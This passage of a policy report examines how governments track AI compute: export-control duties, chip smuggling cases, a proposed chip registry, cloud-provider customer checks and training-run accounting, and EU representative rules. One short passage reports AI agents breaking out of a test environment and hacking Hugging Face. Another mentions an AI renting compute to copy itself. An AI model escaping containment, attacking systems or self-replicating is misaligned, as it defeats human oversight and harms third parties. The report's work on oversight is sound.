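Congress has also been considering a bill that would give BIS the power it now says it already has. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, partly because many people saw a gap in the agency's authority. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, argued in June that existing law lets foreign adversaries train models on controlled chips through the cloud. According to WilmerHale,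 BIS itself had pressed for the bill, which has not become law. A company challenging the rule would surely ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the old one was sufficient.

The duties on exporters look legally safer than the duties on operators. Barring an American company from shipping a chip for a particular use is ordinary export control. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes guidance, issued before the November rule, that the existing licence requirement for companies from restricted countries applied worldwide. It is harder to explain why a Norwegian firm needs American permission to keep renting out machines it already owns. WilmerHale noted that BIS had not identified which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

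BIS can still put pressure on those firms even if a court finds against it. It has warned that operators that miss the 90-day deadline could face "future export restrictions", and a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers. That threat may be enough to make most large operators apply, but it won't sway an operator that doesn't plan to buy from an American supplier again.

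BIS claims that the older provision always covered remote use, and it has invited companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves, though some may have relied on BIS's earlier advice. An operator that answers an exporter's questions honestly could therefore be documenting its own past violation.

### How smugglers got past the sellers

The known smuggling cases predate the November rule, but exporters already had to investigate suspicious buyers. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a case the US Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper. The department says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Prosecutors alleged that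 other people in the network bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company.

An exporter that checked the named customer in such a case would have found a buyer, an address and a payment, because the false statement was about what would happen after the purchase.

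In a larger case, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a sales manager and a contractor in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge the company. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for Chinese buyers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors who came to check that the real ones were still there.

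If those allegations are true, the customer's paperwork was false, some of the seller's staff knew it, and the physical inspection that should have exposed both was staged. Questioning the customer further would have produced more false answers. An auditor who switched on a random sample of the machines, or matched their chips to factory records, would have had a better chance of detecting the deception.

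### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

Megaspeed is a data-centre operator based in Singapore and a former customer of Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology. US officials have been examining whether it diverted chips to China, and the Justice Department is investigating. These remain allegations, and the company records and customs data behind them can be interpreted in more than one way.

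Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still looking into whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* (2026) dates that decision to June 2025.

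More than a year before BIS began treating an unanswered question as presumptive knowledge, Nvidia thus treated a blocked inspection as a reason to stop selling. The decision could affect only future orders, because Megaspeed already had its earlier purchases. An exporter's strongest sanction is to withhold the next shipment, which matters little to a buyer that already has the hardware it wanted.

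Huang also acknowledged having a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, from late 2024 until early 2026, and not telling Nvidia's board. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denied believing that she was a spy and said he gave her no confidential information. The undisclosed conflict of interest is a problem for an intermediary that has to vet its own customers, whatever the truth about Megaspeed. The general counsel nonetheless cut off sales to Megaspeed during the relationship, and Huang testified that he learned of the decision only later.

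Huang was more definite about smuggling in general. He told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He placed the diversion far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". The November rule now expects exporters to look roughly that far down the chain, though they have to do so through the data centre's records. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

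Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying and pointed to his earlier claims that Nvidia tracked every chip. Nvidia still doesn't know what happened at Megaspeed, which would be hard to explain if it could track every chip. More likely, Nvidia knows its direct customers well but knows little about the later owners of its chips.

### How many chips are missing

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of the total. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting contain evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates that the total is probably higher, with a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent chance that the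 true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The bottom of that range is close to the documented cases. It requires no assumption about hidden smuggling, but it relies on some allegations that courts have not tested. The top depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators have missed, which nobody can observe directly. Even the documented amount would fill almost 400 clusters of the size that triggers the November rule.

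The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. An earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025), also extrapolated from known cases. They concluded that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls.

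Trade statistics can help detect smuggling without relying on prosecutors or journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference if sellers hid the shipments from Malaysian customs and buyers declared them in China. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains a controlled chip. The gap makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more plausible but does not show how many chips were involved.

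Smuggling is only one source of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity abroad, and attributes most of it to domestic chips and remote access. If that is right, the rental controls in the November rule may matter more than additional border checks.

### A registry of chips

In most of these cases, no single record tracked the chip. The designer knew the first buyer, a reseller knew the second, and a customs office had a form describing the shipment. Several researchers have proposed a registry that would combine these records.

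In a 2023 working paper for CNAS, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, Fist and Grunewald argued for combining a registry with random inspections. A longer study from the same period, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined the routes smugglers might use to obtain large numbers of chips. Sastry and colleagues later discussed an international registry, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers.

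In its simplest form, the registry would hold an entry for each chip with its identifying number, owner and location. The manufacturer would create the entry, and both parties to any later sale would report it. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 chips to a server maker, which sells them to a reseller in Singapore. If the reseller then sells 600 to a data centre in Malaysia, the registry should show that the reseller still has the other 400. If the reseller claims that it sold those to a university, the university must confirm that it has them.

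The authority can compare these reports without deciding which company is honest. A seller that invents a customer needs someone to confirm the purchase, and a buyer that passes chips to China must either report a sale or remain responsible for them. Two colluding companies can still file matching false reports, and a shell company can close before anyone visits. The registry would at least show the last company recorded as holding the chips and who had sold to it before.

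Inspections are what would connect the entries to real hardware. If a fraction *d* of an owner's registered chips is missing, and an inspector asks to see *n* of them chosen at random from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one missing is approximately:

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the chips were missing, checking a sample of 30 would reveal this about 96 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a similar chance of finding out. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many chips the owner has, so inspecting a very large data centre need not take much longer than inspecting a medium-sized one.

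This calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a registered chip from a substitute. A number printed on a label would not be enough, since smugglers have allegedly replaced labels and built dummy servers. The inspector would have to read an identifier from the chip itself, and that identifier would have to be hard to copy. A registry would also be incomplete at first, because millions of AI chips are already in use and their owners would have to declare them.

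Parts of such a system are appearing separately. The monthly reports under the November rule record some sales, but only for American companies in five countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared those figures, BIS could compare an exporter's report with the importer's and check whether a data centre reported to run 5,000 chips uses enough electricity to do so.

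A registry would be much less useful against renting, because a Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips that stay in the rack where their owner registered them, and every entry would still be correct.

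## Training runs measured and reported by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who has used its chips and for how long, while a chip registry can't show who is renting them. The proposal to require providers to check their customers and report their largest training runs comes mainly from two papers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should require cloud providers to run Know Your Customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting very large amounts of computing power. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. In 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues asked whether providers could also check what those customers were doing.

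In 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted to close that gap without banning Chinese customers, because they expected that under a ban American firms would lose market share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They also thought that renting gives a government more control than selling. A provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut it off at any time. A seller can't take back an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. The November 2026 export rule is somewhat similar to this reasoning, since it requires licences for data centres only above a set amount of computing power.

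Their scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill. The government would regularly reassess the threshold with the industry. Above it, providers would keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and encourage other countries to adopt compatible rules.

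KYC can establish who rented the chips but not whether the customer is using them as promised. Heim and colleagues therefore added two technical checks. Workload classification identifies the kind of work the chips are doing, and compute accounting estimates how many operations the work took. To find out whether providers could do either, the team studied the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

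### What a provider can observe

Cloud providers don't normally read their customers' code or data. Their terms usually allow it only with the customer's permission, when the law requires it, or when it's necessary to keep the cluster working. But providers collect a lot of other information for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. Heim and colleagues sorted this information by how a regulator might use it and how a customer might falsify it.

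| Evidence | Examples | Do providers collect it? | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address, login times | Yes | By giving false details, which is often easy |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | By running the work differently, probably more slowly |
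| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips are, how fast data moves through their memory | Some do | By running the work differently, probably more slowly |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest evidence to fake, but they don't show whether the customer trained one large model or twenty small ones, or ran a chatbot.

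Network traffic helps separate these cases. Chips training one model together exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas chips serving a chatbot have to send answers to outside users. The provider also meters the data entering and leaving its cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job. Power draw is a cruder signal. A machine uses much more electricity when working than when idle, but power doesn't rise in a straight line with the amount of computing, so the provider has to calibrate its estimates for each type of chip.

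A provider cannot learn from these measurements which data a customer trained on, what design the model has or whether anyone ran a particular safety test on it. Finding out would require access to the code and data, unless security hardware in the chips can eventually prove such facts without revealing the rest. Even if the provider never reads the code, detailed measurements from inside a machine could reveal something about the customer's data. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to state clearly in their terms of service what they measure, how they store it and who may use it.

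### Checking who the customer is

A cloud provider typically holds a customer's legal name, bank details and tax number, and often identity documents and a record of where its staff log in. This is enough for billing, but a front company can supply all of it truthfully. Sophgo was a real chip designer that placed a real order with TSMC, and the dies ended up with Huawei.

Heim and colleagues drew on the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers. A bank may commission an intelligence report on the customer and on its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it. A cloud provider couldn't afford this for every student who rents a chip for an afternoon, but it could for customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, since even a $50,000 report would add very little to the bill. Privacy laws in some countries may restrict what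 a provider can collect or share, so Heim and colleagues recommended common standards across jurisdictions.

Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that a customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly so that an AI system could not rent computing power on its own to make copies of itself.

An identity check works best when the provider can refuse a customer before the work starts. It is less useful against a company that passes the check honestly and later trains a model for someone else, so the provider also has reason to know what its chips are used for.

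### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues divided AI work into four stages. Developers experiment with designs, train a model on a large dataset, refine it with further training, and deploy it to users. They concluded that providers could probably recognise training or deployment on a very large scale.

The simplest way to identify a likely large training run uses only the rental contract. In 2024, a customer that asked for tens of thousands of AI accelerators joined by a very fast network was much more likely than others to be planning one. The provider can then check whether the chips behave as they would in training, all staying busy at a fairly constant level, communicating in regular patterns and exchanging little with the outside world. It can also ask the customer to declare the purpose of the work and compare the declaration with its measurements. If a customer claims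 to be running a chatbot but its 30,000 chips send almost nothing to the internet for six weeks, the provider should ask for an explanation.

The best evidence that software can make such comparisons comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2022, Tang and colleagues released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which includes measurements from inside the machines for more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. Weiss and colleagues used it to train classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues cite similar accuracy in studies of other high-performance computing, including some that used only power draw.

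They gave three reasons to doubt that commercial providers would do as well. Researchers had mostly generated the labelled examples by running the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The studies also covered few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

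The 95 per cent figure is for recognising a model's architecture, so it does not estimate how often a provider would correctly judge whether a training run is unusually large. The test jobs were also run by researchers who had no reason to disguise them, whereas a developer that wants to avoid a report might add idle periods or send meaningless traffic to the internet. This would slow its training, but the developer might accept the delay.

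The size of the false-alarm problem depends on how rare the real cases are. Take a provider whose customers run 10,000 AI jobs a year, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and assume that its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds:

- real runs flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- other jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms would be correct. To make 90 per cent of them correct while catching the same number of real runs, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 9,500.

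A provider can use billing records to reduce false alarms more cheaply. If only 40 of the 10,000 jobs had enough chips for long enough to reach the reporting threshold, the provider can ignore the other 9,960. The same classifier would then raise 1.5 false alarms and 9.5 correct ones a year, so about 86 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Staff could investigate all 11 by hand.

Heim and colleagues outlined a process in roughly this order. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, runs or simulates known jobs on it, and uses the results to set its detection rules. It then checks the identity of every customer that wants this hardware, takes a declaration, tests the declaration against its measurements, and investigates when the result is uncertain. Filtering first reduces false alarms but not missed runs. A classifier that misses 5 per cent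 of honest runs would probably miss a larger share of those a developer had tried to hide.

### Counting the operations

Compute accounting does not depend on recognising the job. A provider that knows how many chips a customer had, and for how long, can estimate the total with a short formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. The peak speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second, which is twice the 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps that determine its TPP. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so at 34 per cent utilisation one chip completes

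989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

and a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 38,000 chips, well below the 60,000 that Heim and colleagues estimated. By this formula, 60,000 H100s would pass 10^26 after about 57 days.

The paper does not state the peak speed it used, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Its number would be right if each chip had a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second, but that does not match the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers. It would also be right at 22 per cent utilisation, or for a run of roughly two months instead of three. A shorter run seems the simplest explanation, but this is a guess. The difference could matter in practice, because a provider that watched only customers with at least 60,000 H100s would overlook one with 40,000, which could cross the threshold in 90 days.

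On the same assumptions, the 758 H100s that trigger the export rule would complete

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

in 90 days, a fiftieth of 10^26. They would need about 15 months to reach even 10^25.

A provider knows two of the four quantities, the number of chips and the time, from its own billing records. It has more trouble determining the other two. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a provider that assumes 16-bit training will count only half the operations of a customer that uses 8-bit numbers throughout. That customer would need about 19,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

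Utilisation matters most near the threshold. A customer that rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days and trains with 16-bit numbers will complete about 7.8 × 10^25 operations at 34 per cent utilisation and slightly more than 10^26 at 45 per cent, though the bill would be the same.

Heim and colleagues distinguished theoretical from empirical estimates of compute use. A provider can make a theoretical estimate from billing records and an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate uses hardware measurements, such as the number of instructions a chip has executed or the rate at which data moves in and out of memory. A provider without access to the inside of the machine can use power draw and network traffic instead. A provider could use the theoretical estimate to find the few customers worth examining, then take measurements only for them.

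Even a perfect measurement gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because some of the operations may have gone to failed experiments or other projects. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to record how fast a customer computes, partly to catch a developer that moves a half-trained model between providers.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

US law came close to requiring cloud providers to report some training runs. Executive Order 14110 assigned the reporting duty according to the developer's nationality. American developers had to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations under the Defense Production Act. For foreign developers, the order assigned the reporting to the cloud provider under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use against foreign threats. Providers would therefore not have had to report on American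 customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the providers' checks to domestic customers.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the foreign half. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues relayed a presidential advisory committee's criticism that such broad identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. The proposal by Heim and colleagues avoided much of this by covering only customers who use computing power on the scale of a frontier model.

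Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation left in force Executive Order 13984, signed by Trump in January 2021, which told the department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. That order was a response to foreign hackers, so a rule based on it alone would give the government customers' names but no reports of training runs. The strongest customer checks in US law now come from the November 2026 export rule, which does not cover data centres in the United States.

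California tried to regulate providers directly. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill mainly about developers' safety duties, with a separate section for anyone operating a computing cluster. The bill defined such a cluster much as the executive order had. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
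- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was running.

The bill did not require the operator to notify anyone when a large run began, so the state would have had to know whom to ask about. Even so, it combined recording, checking and the ability to refuse service, and it applied to domestic customers too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

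### Laws that rely on the developer

Newsom then signed a narrower law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), which left out the duties for cluster operators. SB 53 requires certain frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning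 that it will.

These laws are cheaper to run than provider reporting, and they can require developers to disclose things a provider can't see, such as the results of safety tests. But the regulator receives only the developer's account, and the law's definitions determine which events must be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A cloud provider's report on training compute would not have revealed the attack either, since the agents were already trained.

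California may soon need the kind of measurement that SB 53 left out. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026. They include a power to limit recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI to design more capable AI without human input. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would do this by capping the computing power a company can devote to AI research done by AI systems. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

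Enforcing such a cap would require measuring how a company divides its computing power. Compute accounting could supply the total, but the share used for AI research would be much harder to identify, because a model designing experiments may look to a provider much like a model helping a customer with software. The methods of Heim and colleagues sort work by its technical pattern and can't determine its purpose. The provider would have to rely on the company's declaration or inspect its records, and some of the largest developers run their own data centres.

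### Whether 10^26 operations still marks the frontier

All of these schemes assume that the most capable models take the most computing power to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence against a simple version of that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to a proposal that AI companies pace their progress by agreeing to limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training refines it. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement.

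The threshold in Executive Order 14110 would therefore have missed most of one leading company's releases that year. SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so most of the 2026 Claude models would not qualify. But a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under the law.

Most of these models would remain below the threshold even if regulators also counted the later stages of training. The case for counting them is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, can greatly increase its abilities. IT之家 relays Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. However, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure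 of 10^26 already includes reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may also make classification harder. The model spends much of this training generating answers, so the work could look to a provider more like deployment than like the steady training run that Heim and colleagues described in 2024. Providers would need to test their classifiers on this kind of training before relying on them.

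Kaplan said only "most", which allows for larger models, and he still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations. He guessed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and estimated that later improvements in training had cut the computing needed for a model of that quality to about a third. If this outsider's estimates are right, a developer would have had to report Fable 5.0 under a 10^26 threshold, but an equally capable later model would be right at it.

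Governments could lower the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations because it could burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times above the cutoff. Kaplan's disclosure, four days later, suggests the gap is often much smaller, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were less than ten times above 10^25 or were below it. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,800 H100s for 90 days. Providers would have to check more customers at that level, but those customers would still be companies spending millions of dollars on computing.

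Another option is to replace compute with more direct signs of danger. Heim and colleagues suggested the type of training data, the model's architecture, or how much access a deployed system has to the outside world. These might be better guides to risk, but a provider can't observe most of them without reading the customer's code and data. Compute remains attractive partly because providers can measure it.

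Providers could also apply the threshold to each customer's annual total instead of to each model. A developer that uses 20,000 H100s for a year at 34 per cent utilisation completes about 2 × 10^26 operations, even if none of its models takes more than 10^26. An annual total would bring that developer to the regulator's attention, and the regulator could then ask about its individual models. It would also flag companies that only run chatbots or rank videos, which is acceptable if they only have to answer a questionnaire but not if their service is suspended.

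Customer totals would not help with a developer that has no reporting provider, which was the concern in backslashN's post. Some proposals for international agreements assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If the necessary size keeps falling, governments will have more clusters to monitor, and some of them will contain smuggled chips. The nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted would be enough for seven clusters of 38,000 chips, the size needed to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, or for more than 70 clusters of the size needed for 10^25.

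## Authorised representatives, testing laboratories and security consultants

Chip exporters and cloud providers learn about their customers by trading with them. Governments have also given checking roles to outsiders that neither sell nor use computing power. The EU requires foreign AI developers to appoint a local representative, the United States requires a laboratory to test some chips bound for China, and the US Commerce Department has approved a security consultant for a supercomputer in Saudi Arabia. These outsiders don't profit from the chips or models themselves, but the company they check usually pays them.

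| | EU authorised representative | US testing laboratory | Security consultant in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The developer | The exporter | Commerce approves it; nobody has explained publicly who selects it |
| Who pays | The developer, by contract | Presumably the exporter | Probably the operator |
| What it sees | The developer's documents | A sample of chips before export | The operator's controls, hardware records and user approvals |
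| What it vouches for | That the documents exist and the developer has met its duties | That the chips do not exceed their stated specification | That the operator meets its export-licence conditions |
| If it is wrong | The developer risks a fine; the representative apparently does not | BIS can disqualify it | Unsettled |

### The EU's authorised representative

Since August 2025, Article 54 of the EU's AI Act has required developers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on the EU market. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that EU laws on data protection and medical devices already require similar representatives. The AI Act representative is the closest existing equivalent to a registered agent for training-run disclosures, because its files include the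 amount of compute used to train the model.

The developer appoints the representative through a written mandate. According to the text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the mandate must empower the representative to:

- verify that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other obligations for general-purpose models;
- keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the model goes on the market;
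- give the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these rules, the information it needs to check compliance;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action concerning the model, including after another company builds it into a product.

The AI Office can address the representative as well as the developer, or instead of it. If the developer is in Seoul or Shenzhen, the office at least has someone in the EU who must answer.

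Annex XI to the Act, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the documentation must contain, including where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, the number of operations used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A representative can check some of these figures against each other. Suppose a developer in Seoul documents a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the run actually used 1.2 × 10^25. At 34 per cent utilisation, 8 × 10^24 operations would take a single H100 about 6.6 million hours. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the documented run would use about 8.6 gigawatt-hours and the actual run about 12.9. A representative who found the higher energy figure in the file would have reason to ask about it.

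But the developer supplies both the energy and compute figures. If it doesn't know how much energy it used, the annex allows it to estimate the energy from the compute, and the representative then learns nothing by comparing the two. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. A representative who relies on the developer's documents can't learn about an undeclared run.

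### How much a representative has to check

The duty to verify that a developer has met "all obligations" could be very broad. For a model with systemic risk, these obligations include evaluating the model and attacking it to find its weaknesses, and Friedl points out that checking them could require access to many internal documents. The developer must enable its representative to do the job, but Article 54 does not list the records, staff or systems it must give the representative access to.

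Commercial representatives may offer something narrower. Prighter's *EU AI Act GPAI Rep* (2025), a product page from a firm that sells this service, lists a check that the technical documentation exists, a "compliance check", a certificate and a badge for the customer's website. Article 54 doesn't provide for such a certificate, and visitors to the website can't tell from the badge how thoroughly anyone examined the model.

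Article 54 does not require the representative to have a licence or to be independent of the developer, so a subsidiary in Dublin could apparently represent its American parent. The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate, but it has no list of approved representatives from which to remove a careless one.

The main safeguard is that a representative must end its mandate, and immediately tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think that the developer is breaching the Act. A representative that stays on therefore implies that it knows of no breach. Article 54 provides no milder step, such as a confidential warning while the developer corrects a mistake, so a representative that finds a gap in the documents will probably ask its client to fill it before concluding that the developer is in breach. A representative that resigns loses a client, and the AI Office loses its local contact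 just when it has a reason to investigate. The article also leaves unclear who keeps the 10-year file afterwards.

Developers based in the EU, such as Mistral in France, don't need a representative. Foreign developers are also exempt if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a Chinese developer that trains an open model with more than 10^25 operations would normally need a representative.

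It is less clear what a representative risks by doing the job badly. Friedl argued that representatives could face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The provision he cited, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers representatives appointed under Article 22, for high-risk AI systems, and does not mention Article 54. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* applies fines only to the developer. Yet under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the developer "or its representative" must supply the information the Commission requests. On this reading, a representative that passes on a false compute figure exposes its client to a fine but faces none itself under the Act. The client might still sue it for breach of contract.

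### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler founded Prighter, so he has seen the process from the representative's side but also has an interest in persuading developers to appoint one. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says the requests show that the office now expects developers to have a representative and their documentation in place.

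Some requests concerned the safety and security of models. Mondaq reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. On 1 September the Commission confirmed it had written to more than 30 companies but would not name them or their countries (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)). In October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

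The missing summaries raise doubts about how well representation works. Of the obligations a representative must verify, publishing a summary is the easiest to check because the summary has to be public. Some of these companies may be European or have open-source models, and would need no representative. Others may have put their models on the market before August 2025, in which case the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply. Any remaining foreign companies either had no representative or had one that stayed on despite the missing summary. The published accounts do not mention any representative ending a mandate, or any penalty for failing to appoint a representative.

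The Commission can also examine a model without relying on anyone the developer has hired. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can appoint independent experts and require the developer to give them access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the experts are testing.

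Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, managers, staff or resources shared with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare its interests, and the developer can object to the choice. Experts carry out individual evaluations when the Commission calls for them. The authorised representative has a continuing role, but none of these independence tests applies to it.

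### The laboratory for chips going to China

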